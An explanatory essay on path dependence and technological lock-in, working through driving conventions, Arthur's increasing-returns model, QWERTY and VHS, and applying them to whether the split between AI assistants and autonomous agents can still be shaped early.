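# Path dependence and early windows for steering technology trajectories

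## What path dependence means and why it matters for AI assistants and agents

A historical process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on the merits of the options. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain why some technologies stay in use long after the reasons for choosing them have gone. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example and also the most disputed. The width of railway track is another example. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. *Path Dependence* (Puffert, 2008) traces that width to the British engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from tramways for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and used it for steam railways without reconsidering which width was best.

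Path dependence matters for AI because it affects whether and when efforts to steer the technology are worthwhile. People now work with AI systems in two broad ways. An assistant, such as ChatGPT in its original form, responds to a person's requests and leaves each further step to that person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little or no approval between steps. If the usual division of work between people and AI systems, called the interaction paradigm, is still undecided, a small effort now (a research grant, a free software tool, a purchasing rule in one government department) may do what a very large effort could not do ten years from now. If one arrangement is already firmly established, the same money would do more elsewhere. It is also possible that early events never had any influence here because one arrangement was always going to prevail, in which case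 the effort would be wasted at any date.

### The side of the road

The side of the road people drive on is the simplest example. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Peyton Young (1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, because conforming is each person's best choice when everyone else conforms. He points out that without a convention, two drivers who met on a road would have to get out and negotiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats driving on the right in the United States as a convention because nothing about roads or human bodies dictates which side to use. It does not treat eating and sleeping as conventions, even though everyone does them.

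Simple arithmetic shows how such a choice becomes fixed. Let *p* be the share of drivers who keep right. A driver who keeps right passes a random oncoming car safely with probability *p*, and a driver who keeps left does so with probability 1 − *p*. Keeping right is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, and its advantage grows as more drivers do it. Economists say a technology has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The process has two stable outcomes, everyone on the right and everyone on the left.

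If a hundred drivers are split evenly, persuading two of the left-hand drivers to switch sides gives the other 48 a reason to follow. Once 95 drive on the right, persuading ten of them to switch achieves nothing, because 85 still keep right and the ten have every reason to go back. More than 45 would have to switch at once to tip the balance. This second situation is lock-in, a state in which each adopter keeps choosing the leading technology and only a large outside push would cause a switch. A window is a period in which a small intervention can noticeably change which option wins. In this example, it lasts as long as *p* stays near one half.

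*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, by the economic historian Paul David (2000), defines a process as path dependent if the long-run probabilities of its possible outcomes change because of its own history. A marble on a ridge between two bowls is path dependent because its early movements affect which bowl it ends up in, while a marble that always rolls to the bottom of the same bowl is not, however erratic its route. In David's usage, lock-in begins when the marble enters one of the two bowls, after which only an outside shock will get it out.

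Real driving rules took longer to settle than one might guess. The economics blog post *Switching conventions* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) reports that Quebec and Ontario once drove on the right while British Columbia drove on the left; Canada began moving to a single rule in the 1920s, and Newfoundland and Labrador switched only in 1947. A 1903 Baedeker guide warned travellers that the rule varied between parts of Italy. So a choice can be firmly settled within a town or province while it is still open for the country as a whole.

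Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows how much work it takes to change a standard once it is established. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament overruled them in 1963, and the country changed sides before dawn on Sunday, 3 September 1967, after four years of public education. Workers had to remove or replace some 350,000 signs. The switch worked, so lock-in isn't always permanent. But it took a national government that could order every driver off the road for a few hours, and few people who hope to influence a technology have comparable power.

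### Three claims that need separate evidence

When people say that history locked in a technology, they may mean that early events mattered, that the result is hard to reverse, or that the result is worse than an available alternative. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, but writers often conflate them, which causes much of the disagreement over path dependence.

Sydow (2009), who studies path dependence in organisations, warns that the term comes close to a truism if it means only that the past influences the present. A useful claim of path dependence is that a different early event could easily have happened and would have made a lasting difference to the outcome. For example, Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed rails 5 feet 6 inches apart. Puffert argues that if they had won, the later history of railway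 gauge around the world would have been different, perhaps far different.

How hard a technology is to reverse depends on switching costs, which researchers can at least try to measure. This difficulty alone is weak evidence that early events led to the technology's adoption, because a technology can be hard to displace simply because it is good.

The contentious claim is that path dependence leads to a worse result. From the start, Brian Arthur, the economist who built the best-known model of the process, listed the outcome's *potential* inefficiency separately from its inflexibility and unpredictability (Arthur 1983, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*). David likewise allows that a process may lock in to the best option, to one that is as good as any other, or to one that everybody later regrets. Driving on the right in France is the result of history and would be very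 costly to change, but it leaves nobody worse off. Sweden, by contrast, drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and more than 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suit right-hand traffic. This mismatch led to head-on collisions when drivers pulled out to overtake on narrow roads.

Whether a better alternative counts as "available" depends on how one treats the cost of switching to it. Puffert reports that many railway engineers today would prefer a gauge broader than Stephenson's but do not think the gain would repay the cost of converting the track. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of the path dependence literature, would not say the world is stuck with an inferior gauge. They consider an outcome inefficient in a sense that matters only if switching would pay for itself after every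 cost, and they hold that nobody has demonstrated such a case. David replies that this test takes the costs of switching as given, although people might have avoided some of them by choosing differently at the beginning.

For anyone deciding whether to act early, David's reply matters more than the verdict on any particular railway or keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that it is too late to profit from a change, but an inexpensive decision thirty years earlier could still have left everyone better off. People at the beginning seldom know which decision that is. David would therefore have governments keep options open after markets tend to settle, rather than pick winners. In the meantime, governments would pay for better information and ask of each market whether now is the time to act. Waiting also has a downside, because people go without the benefits of a choice they could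 already have made.

### From autocomplete to the unsupervised agent

"Assistant" and "agent" refer to ranges on a scale of autonomy that is older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, traces the scale to a ten-level version that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For language-model systems, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

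A small repair job shows what moves along the scale. A firm's billing program sets the due date of each invoice one month after the date of issue. On 31 January it crashes, because there is no 31 February. Somebody has to find and fix the faulty line, test the change and release the new version to customers. Somebody also has to decide whether those invoices fall due on the last day of February or in the first days of March, a question about money and contracts that can't be settled by reading the code.

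| Form of AI | Who finds the fault | Who picks the due date | Who edits and tests the code | Who releases the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Programmer | Programmer | Programmer, with suggested lines | Programmer |
| Chat assistant | Programmer, with the assistant's help | Programmer, if she notices the question | Programmer, often with pasted code | Programmer |
| Supervised agent | Agent | Programmer, or agent subject to her approval | Agent | Programmer approves, agent carries out |
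| Unsupervised agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Autocomplete offers the next few lines as the programmer types, and she accepts or ignores them. With a chat assistant, she describes the crash, pastes in the code and gets back an explanation and a corrected version. Feng and colleagues put both at the operator level because she still plans the work and carries it out. But the chat assistant's corrected version will treat the due date one way or the other, and a programmer in a hurry may paste it in without seeing that there was a choice.

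A supervised agent receives the bug report, reads the program, reproduces the crash, edits the files and runs the tests. The amount of supervision varies. At the consultant level, the agent would stop to ask which due date the firm wants. At the approver level, it would choose the end of February and ask only for approval of the finished change. The programmer makes the final decision in both cases, but it is easy to approve a change without thinking, and Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver level. An unsupervised agent chooses the date, tests the change and releases it. The programmer can read the log afterwards, and in the strict version of the observer level her only control is an off-switch.

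Autonomy in this sense differs from power. An unsupervised program that only does sums has high autonomy but can do little harm, while a closely supervised agent with access to a firm's bank account has low autonomy but could do a lot of harm. Labels also vary between scales. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the "consultant" is the human. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews, the consultant is the AI, and the word marks a much lower level of autonomy.

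Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a developer can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability. In their worked example, the model, its tools, its environment and the user's request all stay the same, and only the user's role changes from level to level. This shows that the choice exists, but not that competing firms will feel free to make it, and *Defining AI Agents* notes that in Morris and colleagues' scale the levels of autonomy rise together with the generality of the system. If greater capability pulls every developer towards unsupervised systems whatever happened before, early interventions cannot change the outcome. If developers have a real choice about autonomy, which habits and products form first could matter a great deal.

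People who prefer the assistant end mostly cite oversight and skill. A person who takes each step can catch a mistake before it spreads and can answer for the result, which matters most where errors are expensive or the law requires someone to be responsible. She also keeps practising her trade. People who prefer the agent end cite speed and saved labour. The invoice bug gets fixed overnight while the programmer works on something harder. Feng and colleagues add that in some very complex tasks, a human who steps in may make the result worse. But *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even among people who use systems at the low end of the autonomy scale, so using a chat assistant doesn't guarantee that a person keeps thinking for herself.

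### Which paradigm?

The term "AI paradigm" is also ambiguous. People who say the paradigm is settled, or still open, may be referring to the vendor that supplies the system, or to the interface, such as a chat box, a code editor or a list of delegated jobs. They may also mean the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, or the way developers train models, for instance whether they reward a good single reply or the completion of a long task.

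In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) applies the theory of path dependence to AI and expects early choices of architecture, data, interface, platform and training to have lasting effects on later systems. He supports this largely with historical analogies, which he describes as heuristic, so his list is better read as places to look for lock-in than as a finding that it has occurred in any of them.

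These choices may not become fixed at the same time. Nearly everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, but car makers still compete for every buyer. Similarly, the chat box could become universal while users move freely between companies. Or one company might keep its customers for decades while gradually updating its product from an assistant into an agent. A harness can change faster than the interface or the customer base, since a developer can put the same model behind an autocomplete tool or inside a loop that runs all night. Training may change more slowly if developers have built their data and tests around one style of work.

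An intervention can change one of these choices without changing the others. A rule requiring vendors to let users take their chat histories elsewhere would make it easier to switch vendors, but the programmer with the invoice bug would still type her question into a box and paste back the answer.

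## How increasing returns let small events decide a contest

Unlike the drivers in the road example, who were all alike and didn't care which side won, people choosing a technology usually have their own preferences, so each has some reason to hold out against the crowd. Brian Arthur built his model to find out what happens to these differences in preference under increasing returns. He circulated it as a working paper in 1983. Four leading journals rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, before the Economic Journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

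### Two kinds of adopter

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People adopt one at a time, each when her old machine wears out, and keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Each person's payoff from a technology is how well it suits her plus a bonus for every earlier adoption of it. The bonus might come from a larger network of users or from accumulated experience, as when supersonic aircraft improved quickly once engineers had flown some.

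Write *b* for what B is worth to an S-type when nobody else uses it, *a* for what A is worth to her, and *s* for the bonus per earlier adoption. If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> people have already adopted each technology, she gives up B and takes A when

*a* + *s* *n*<sub>A</sub> > *b* + *s* *n*<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *s*.

The left side of the second inequality is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of her preference, measured in adoptions. The condition for an R-type to abandon A is the mirror image.

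Suppose everyone's preference is worth 0.95 and each earlier adoption is worth 0.1. An S-type then switches to A once A's lead exceeds 9.5, which means a lead of at least 10 adopters. From that point everybody chooses A, the R-types because they prefer it and the S-types because its lead outweighs their own preference. Each new adoption lengthens the lead, so no later arrival has a reason to choose differently, and A is locked in.

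The order of arrival alone can decide the contest, even when the people and their tastes stay the same. If ten R-types and ten S-types arrive alternately, each gets what she prefers, and the contest is still open at 10–10. If the ten R-types happen to come first, A leads by 10 when the first S-type arrives, and all twenty people end up with A.

Arthur imagines an observer who knows every payoff but not who will arrive next. He defines a "small event" as one too fine for this observer's model to capture, such as a dog running into the road in front of the island's first drivers. To this observer, the lead behaves like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game that stops at +10 or −10. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* restates the process in this form, although the formula it prints for A's chance under equal odds is the formula for B's.

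Because the game is fair, the average final lead must equal the present lead, *d*. If A wins with probability *p*, the average final lead is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to *d* gives *p* = (*d* + 10)/20, which is one half from a tie. The square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average and has to reach 100, so a contest that starts from a tie lasts 100 adoptions on average. About half of these contests end within 75 adoptions, and more than a third are still running after 100.

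### What a push buys, early and late

Suppose a sponsor recruits two extra adopters for A before anyone else arrives. If both are S-types, the sponsor must pay them 0.95 and 0.85 to give up B, or 1.80 in total. The two adoptions give A a lead of 2 and raise its chance of taking the entire market from 0.5 to 12/20, or 0.6. That is a large gain for a small payment, though B still wins four times in ten.

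The same two adoptions would add 0.1 to A's chance of winning at any point while the contest stayed open, whether A was six adoptions behind or eight ahead. After lock-in they would add nothing. So the window in Arthur's model stays fully open until a particular adoption causes lock-in, rather than closing gradually.

Market shares are a poor guide to when lock-in occurs. If it comes at the hundredth adoption, A has 55 users and B has 45. An observer who looked only at shares would think the market was evenly divided, when it was already too late for a small push to change the outcome. Individual choices are a better guide, because under lock-in even people who prefer B choose A.

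Reversing the result quickly becomes expensive. A lead of 20 adds 2.00 to A's value for each new adopter, so an S-type needs a payment of 2.00 − 0.95 = 1.05 to take B, and an R-type needs 2.00 + 0.95 = 2.95. Each further adoption of A raises both payments by 0.1 and increases the number of people the sponsor must win over. The last two columns below assume that the sponsor pays each new arrival just enough to choose B until A's lead falls to 9, when S-types start choosing B unpaid.

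| A's lead | Payment to an S-type | Payment to an R-type | Adopters to pay | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 2.95 | 11 | 16.50 |
| 50 | 4.05 | 5.95 | 41 | 123.00 |
| 100 | 9.05 | 10.95 | 91 | 500.50 |

Doubling a long lead roughly quadruples the cost of reopening the contest. Once it reopens, A is still nine ahead, and B has only a one in twenty chance of winning.

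A government may want to keep two such technologies, such as road and rail, in balance by subsidising the one that has fallen behind. Arthur calls this a razor-edge. When A leads by 20, a standing subsidy of 1.00 for choosing B changes nobody's choice, while a subsidy of 3.00 moves everybody to B. A subsidy of 2.00 brings back the S-types and leaves the R-types with A, so the contest starts again and could go either way. If a government clearly favours one technology, Arthur advises it to tilt the process at the outset. He adds that the eventual payoff of a young technology is hard to know and that exploring many of them costs money. These are good reasons to hesitate, but they apply at the time when a push is cheap.

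When adopters have stronger preferences, a funder has more time to act, but each sponsored adoption has less effect. If preferences were worth 1.95 instead of 0.95, lock-in would require a lead of 20 and take 400 adoptions on average, four times as long. Two sponsored adoptions would then raise A's chance to only 0.55.

### A window that narrows gradually

In other models of path dependence, early events matter most but the outcome never locks in. In *History Matters*, Hand uses a spreadsheet to simulate the standard example, the Polya urn. The urn starts with one red and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The chance of adding a red ball always equals red's current share, so red's expected final share equals its current share too.

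When the urn holds one ball of each colour, adding a red ball raises red's expected final share from 50% to 66.7%. When it holds 50 of each, adding one raises the share only to 50.5%, and a sponsor would have to add 50 red balls to reach 66.7%. No single draw ends the chance to influence the outcome, but the number of balls needed for the same effect grows with the size of the urn.

Arthur's contest ends with one technology taking every new adopter, whereas the urn settles at some stable mixture. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, but if it starts with 50 of each, red nearly always finishes between 40% and 60%.

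Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, study a broader family of processes in which a technology's chance of being adopted next need not equal its current share. If a technology with 60% of users attracts 80% of newcomers, its share climbs towards a monopoly, but if it attracts 55%, its share falls. A funder deciding how urgent an intervention is would therefore want to know how newcomers respond to a lead, which the leader's current share alone doesn't show.

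### Four properties, and the part played by expectations

Arthur lists four properties of choice under increasing returns: potential inefficiency, inflexibility, unpredictability and non-ergodicity. The table of payments has already shown the inflexibility. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which lock-in survived even when they changed the strength of the network effect by orders of magnitude. But how far the network effect must weaken to end lock-in depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the worked case, S-types would return to B with A 20 ahead if the value of each earlier adoption fell from 0.1 to 0.04. With A 10,000 ahead, that value would have to fall below 0.0001. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude that a break-out requires a third force, such as government policy, acting alongside the market and the technology.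 Their equations show how such a force could destabilise a settled market, but not how strong it would have to be in any real one.

Unpredictability means that an observer who knows all the payoffs can predict that one technology will take the market, and can give the odds, but can't tell which one will win. Non-ergodicity means that small events don't average out. If earlier adoptions had no effect on payoffs, R-types would always choose A, S-types would always choose B, and the shares would approach half each whatever the order of arrival. The same happens under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Arthur argues that small events have a lasting effect only under increasing returns. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, an introduction to the 1989 article, distinguishes this from sensitivity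 to initial conditions. Every contest in the worked case starts from the same tie, and the order in which adopters arrive decides the winner.

The worked case can't show inefficiency, because A and B are equally good. A second example from the 1989 article, which Liebowitz and Margolis critique in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, has no random events. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's once more than thirty people have adopted it. But the first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and B never gets started. The outcome is perfectly predictable but may still be the worse one.

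All of this assumes that adopters look only at the past. Adopters of a standard also care about its future, since a file format is of little use if everybody abandons it next year. An S-type who expects A to prevail may choose A at a tie, and if enough people share her belief, they make it true. Arthur observes that such expectations can fulfil themselves "even if founded on very little", and the 1989 article finds that rational expectations can make lock-in more likely. Expectations can also work against an early leader. Fontana (2008) argues in *Competing technologies and market dominance* that consistently adverse expectations cancelled out one technology's head start in local computer networks. A credible announcement may therefore shift a contest before adoption begins.

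### Where the assumptions give way

In the basic model, the bonus for earlier adoptions grows without limit, but real benefits often level off. Suppose the bonus stops growing after eight adoptions, at 0.8. No lead can then overcome a preference worth 0.95, so S-types keep choosing B indefinitely and the two technologies share the market, an exception Arthur acknowledges. A limit doesn't guarantee sharing, however, because a bonus that stopped at 1.5 could still outweigh the preference and produce lock-in. In *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, Bassanini and Dosi conclude more generally that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly, which depends on how strong the returns are relative to the differences among adopters. Bassanini and Dosi (1998) add that markets can approach monopoly faster than they approach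 stable sharing, so conditions usually change before a shared market settles.

Ownership matters more to anyone hoping to intervene. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that real technologies often have owners, who can plan beyond the next adopter. If B will be worth more in the long run, its owner can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. A's owner can do the same but has less to gain, so B's owner ought to outbid A's. Adopters with full information wouldn't need the payment, since they could all see that B was the better choice for a large group. On this view, bad lock-in happens only if somebody knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from that knowledge.

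This is a strong objection to the 10-and-4 example, where a table lists all the payoffs. It is weaker when nobody yet knows which technology will improve faster. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people may then regret the result, but they don't count it as a market failure. An owner will also bid only for benefits it can charge for, so its bid will be too low if one design's advantage goes to bystanders or consists of preventing mistakes. Strategic owners also make a small sponsor's task harder, because a rival can cancel two sponsored adoptions by buying two of its own.

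### Delegating to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff to the question of how carefully people check what an AI system produces. Hila describes five ways of working with AI, which range from treating every output as a prompt for one's own reasoning to accepting outputs by default. The payoff from a way of working that *n* people have adopted is

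*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* *n*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is the gain from working as others do. The last term is Arthur's. The change is in *P*, which in Hila's account may improve at first and then falls once adoption passes a threshold, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them.

An invented example shows why people might keep delegating even as quality falls. Suppose that work takes one hour unchecked and two hours checked, and that 90% of the unchecked work and all of the checked work is right. Quality per hour is 0.9 for those who delegate and 0.5 for those who check. If the quality of unchecked work later drops to 60%, errors quadruple, but delegating still yields 0.6, so no individual has a reason to go back to checking. Anyone who does falls behind colleagues who produce more, and in Hila's account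 this draws careful users into delegating too. Hila also describes two less gloomy outcomes. In one, a minority keeps checking. In the other, institutions change the payoffs by imposing standards, such as audits and rules on disclosing where a result came from.

The paper is theoretical and contains no data. Hila doesn't estimate the threshold or the value of *r*, and gives the payoff for only one path, so the lead at which people would switch can't be calculated from the model. The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that quality falls as adoption grows. If AI systems improve faster than their users' skills decay, quality would rise instead, and the model would behave much like Arthur's original. Measurements are needed to determine whether AI products show strong feedback of this kind.

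Hila's users choose how much to check, but not what is on offer. Following the political theorist Langdon Winner, Hila describes consumers as adapting their aims to systems they had no part in designing. This fits awkwardly with a model in which many small adopters each move the lead by one. A few laboratories decide how often an AI system stops to ask for approval, and a default setting in a widely used product reaches all of its customers at once. In the worked case, a company that decided on behalf of fifteen adopters could take the contest from a tie to lock-in in one step. The small event that mattered would then be an argument inside a product team, which a funder who recruited users two at a time would probably never have a chance to influence.

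A handful of firms that watch one another and plan ahead also don't arrive in random order, so the odds of 0.5 and 0.6 and the average of 100 adoptions don't apply to AI. The switching condition applies better. Like an S-type, a developer that would rather sell an assistant has a preference of limited strength, and it will build an agent once the customers and tools for agents are worth more to it than that preference.

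## Whether history locks in inferior technologies

In Arthur's model, a worse technology can win if the first few adopters consider only their immediate benefit. Economists have argued for forty years about whether this has happened in real markets, and much of the argument has been about the QWERTY keyboard.

### The case against QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up to strike the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see it. If a bar stuck there, every later keystroke printed the same letter until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout.

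The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Some put the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell more than 70% of English words, on the home row, where a typist's fingers rest. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then produced lock-in. The first was technical interrelatedness, because a typewriter was useful to an office only if typists knew its layout. The second was economies of scale. Each office that bought QWERTY gave typists another reason to learn it, and each new typist made it a better purchase for the next office. The third was that the investment in skill was nearly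 irreversible, because trained typists could not easily unlearn their habits. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

David concluded that competition had led the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He thought the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s was better. His evidence included an Apple advertisement that promised 20–40% faster typing, and US Navy experiments from the 1940s. The Navy had supposedly found that retraining a typist on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

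### The typing tests

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They had trouble finding the Navy's report on retraining typists, and eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak supporters. Their popular account, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes what the Navy did. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak for two hours a day, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28% from a starting speed of 29 words a minute.

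The comparison was unfair in several ways. The report did not explain how the Navy chose either group. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid part of their progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. August Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Galbraith and Kay (2025) name him as the report's author in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a history of the keyboard's design and patents.

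In 1956 Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, published a better test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten typists of matching skill who practised on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch. His sample was small, however, and because all his typists already knew QWERTY, the result is relevant to whether an office should retrain its staff but not to which layout a beginner should learn.

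Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put it at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, while Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the design researcher Donald Norman. With a 5% advantage, an hour's typing on QWERTY would take about 57 minutes on Dvorak. A typist who spent a hundred hours retraining would recover that time after some 2,100 hours of typing, which is about a year for a full-time typist and almost six years for someone who types an hour a day. A beginner would have nothing to unlearn and would gain from the first day if her employer had a Dvorak keyboard.

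Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, uses these small figures to argue against Liebowitz and Margolis. In an ordinary market, a product that is even 2.3% better should beat its rivals unless something blocks it, and David's three conditions are an obvious candidate for what blocked Dvorak. This is a reasonable explanation of why Dvorak failed, but it also implies that the world loses rather little by using QWERTY.

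### Would QWERTY win again?

Popular histories credit QWERTY's victory to a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, beat a man who hunted for each key on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* and found many such contests. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph. One lucky match therefore probably did not decide which keyboard won.

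But David's explanation rests mainly on typing lessons. Liebowitz and Margolis say that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, and Puffert objects that they give no evidence that makers did so when touch typing was new. Whether small events decided the contest depends largely on who taught the first touch typists, and neither side has established that.

Kay studied the typewriter's mechanism. The typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and only 44 bars, some letters had to be neighbours. Kay counted how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (145,000 words) would have struck two letters on neighbouring bars in succession. Galbraith and Kay give the corresponding count for the Dvorak layout.

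| Layout on Sholes's machine | Risky pairs in the book | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | Once in 1,000 words |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | Once in 61 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | Once in 26 words |

Dvorak's layout would therefore have made a worse typewriter in 1873. The counts are also evidence against the story that Sholes designed QWERTY to slow typists down, which Arthur tells in a profile by IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he worked on his model. Separating the troublesome letters would have let typists go faster without jams.

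In 2011 Kay took these counts as strong support for David and Arthur, because QWERTY had solved a problem that no longer exists. Two years later, Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* attributed its success to "technical merit and not historical accident". Galbraith and Kay now deny that QWERTY's persistence is true path dependence, though the evidence has changed much less than how Kay classifies the case.

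The disagreement is partly about which events to imagine changing. If the 1870s happened again with Sholes's machine in the lead, QWERTY would probably win again. If Lucien Crandall's machine had led instead, nobody would have needed a layout that kept typebars apart, because it carried its type on a revolving sleeve. QWERTY may have been the best layout for Sholes's machine, even though that machine owed its lead to luck.

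According to Kay, the Italian, French and German layouts each move a few of QWERTY's letters, and those changes suited each language on Remington's machine. Spain kept plain QWERTY, although it suited Spanish badly. In a Spanish novel, the four letter pairs that distinguish QWERTY from the Italian layout occur 1,330 times, while the Italian layout's own four occur once. Kay suggests that manufacturers thought the Spanish market was too small to justify a special version. If so, Spanish typists got a worse keyboard than one already on sale in Italy, though the difference stopped mattering when typebars disappeared.

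### When is a bad outcome a market failure?

Liebowitz and Margolis sort claims of path dependence into three degrees, according to whether anyone could have done better.

- In **first-degree** path dependence, history determines the outcome but no alternative would have been better, as when a country settles on driving on the right.
- In **second-degree** path dependence, people come to regret the outcome, but they could not have known better when they chose, and changing it now costs too much.
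- In **third-degree** path dependence, the error was avoidable. Somebody could have recognised the better option, a feasible way to reach it existed, and people still ended up with the worse one.

Suppose one of QWERTY's rivals in 1890 would have let typists work 5% faster. If nobody could have discovered this at the time, the case is second-degree, and a government with the same information would have done no better than the market. If manufacturers knew it, and one of them could have profited by giving free lessons on the better keyboard, the case is third-degree. Only the third-degree case is a market failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, because people knew about the gain and could have achieved it but didn't.

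According to Puffert, David replied that the third category is incoherent and that his critics had misunderstood what was at stake. David himself blamed the "wrong system" on the lack of perfect futures markets, meaning that typists and manufacturers in the 1890s had no way to trade on what each layout would be worth decades later. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this lack of foresight as second degree.

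Puffert also objects that the three degrees of path dependence ignore who wins and who loses. A contest between two equally good products may do the public no harm but still be a disaster for one of the firms.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS competed to become the standard for home video recorders from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Betamax came first but lost, although IIASA describes it as the technologically better format. Arthur used the contest to illustrate increasing returns. Rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, which then attracted more buyers to it.

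Puffert summarises a 1992 history of the contest by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who confirmed that this loop existed and eventually led Sony to withdraw Betamax. But the rental market developed late, when VHS was already well ahead. They traced the early lead to three decisions. JVC shared its format with several major competitors, while Sony had no major partner. The VHS group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity. And JVC chose a longer recording time, while Sony chose a smaller cassette, which at first couldn't hold a full American football game. Manufacturers and distributors then moved to VHS because they saw others doing so and expected a single winner.

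Betamax probably wasn't better for most buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers cared most about recording time, and Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette had a lasting advantage. It held more tape, so for any given playing time the tape could run faster and record a better picture. Arthur had only tentatively suggested that the market chose the inferior format, on the condition that Betamax's picture was better, as was commonly believed.

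The videotape story fails as an example of the market choosing an inferior product, but it is better evidence that early decisions matter. If Sony had found partners sooner or made a larger cassette, rental shops might have filled their shelves with Betamax. These decisions were deliberate strategies of large, competing firms, however, rather than random events.

### A reactor for submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Rival designs used heavy water, or graphite with a gas coolant. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light water to the US Navy, which had developed it for submarines. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to quickly demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology. In Puffert's summary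 of the argument, this political aim outweighed the search for the most efficient design. Engineers adapted the submarine reactor for power stations, and the experience they gained made light water the rational choice for the next station too.

Arthur describes many small adopters, but in this case a few decisions by naval and government officials gave one design its lead, for reasons that had little to do with the cost of electricity. Anyone hoping to change the path would have needed to persuade those officials. Persuading individual power companies ten years later would have achieved much less.

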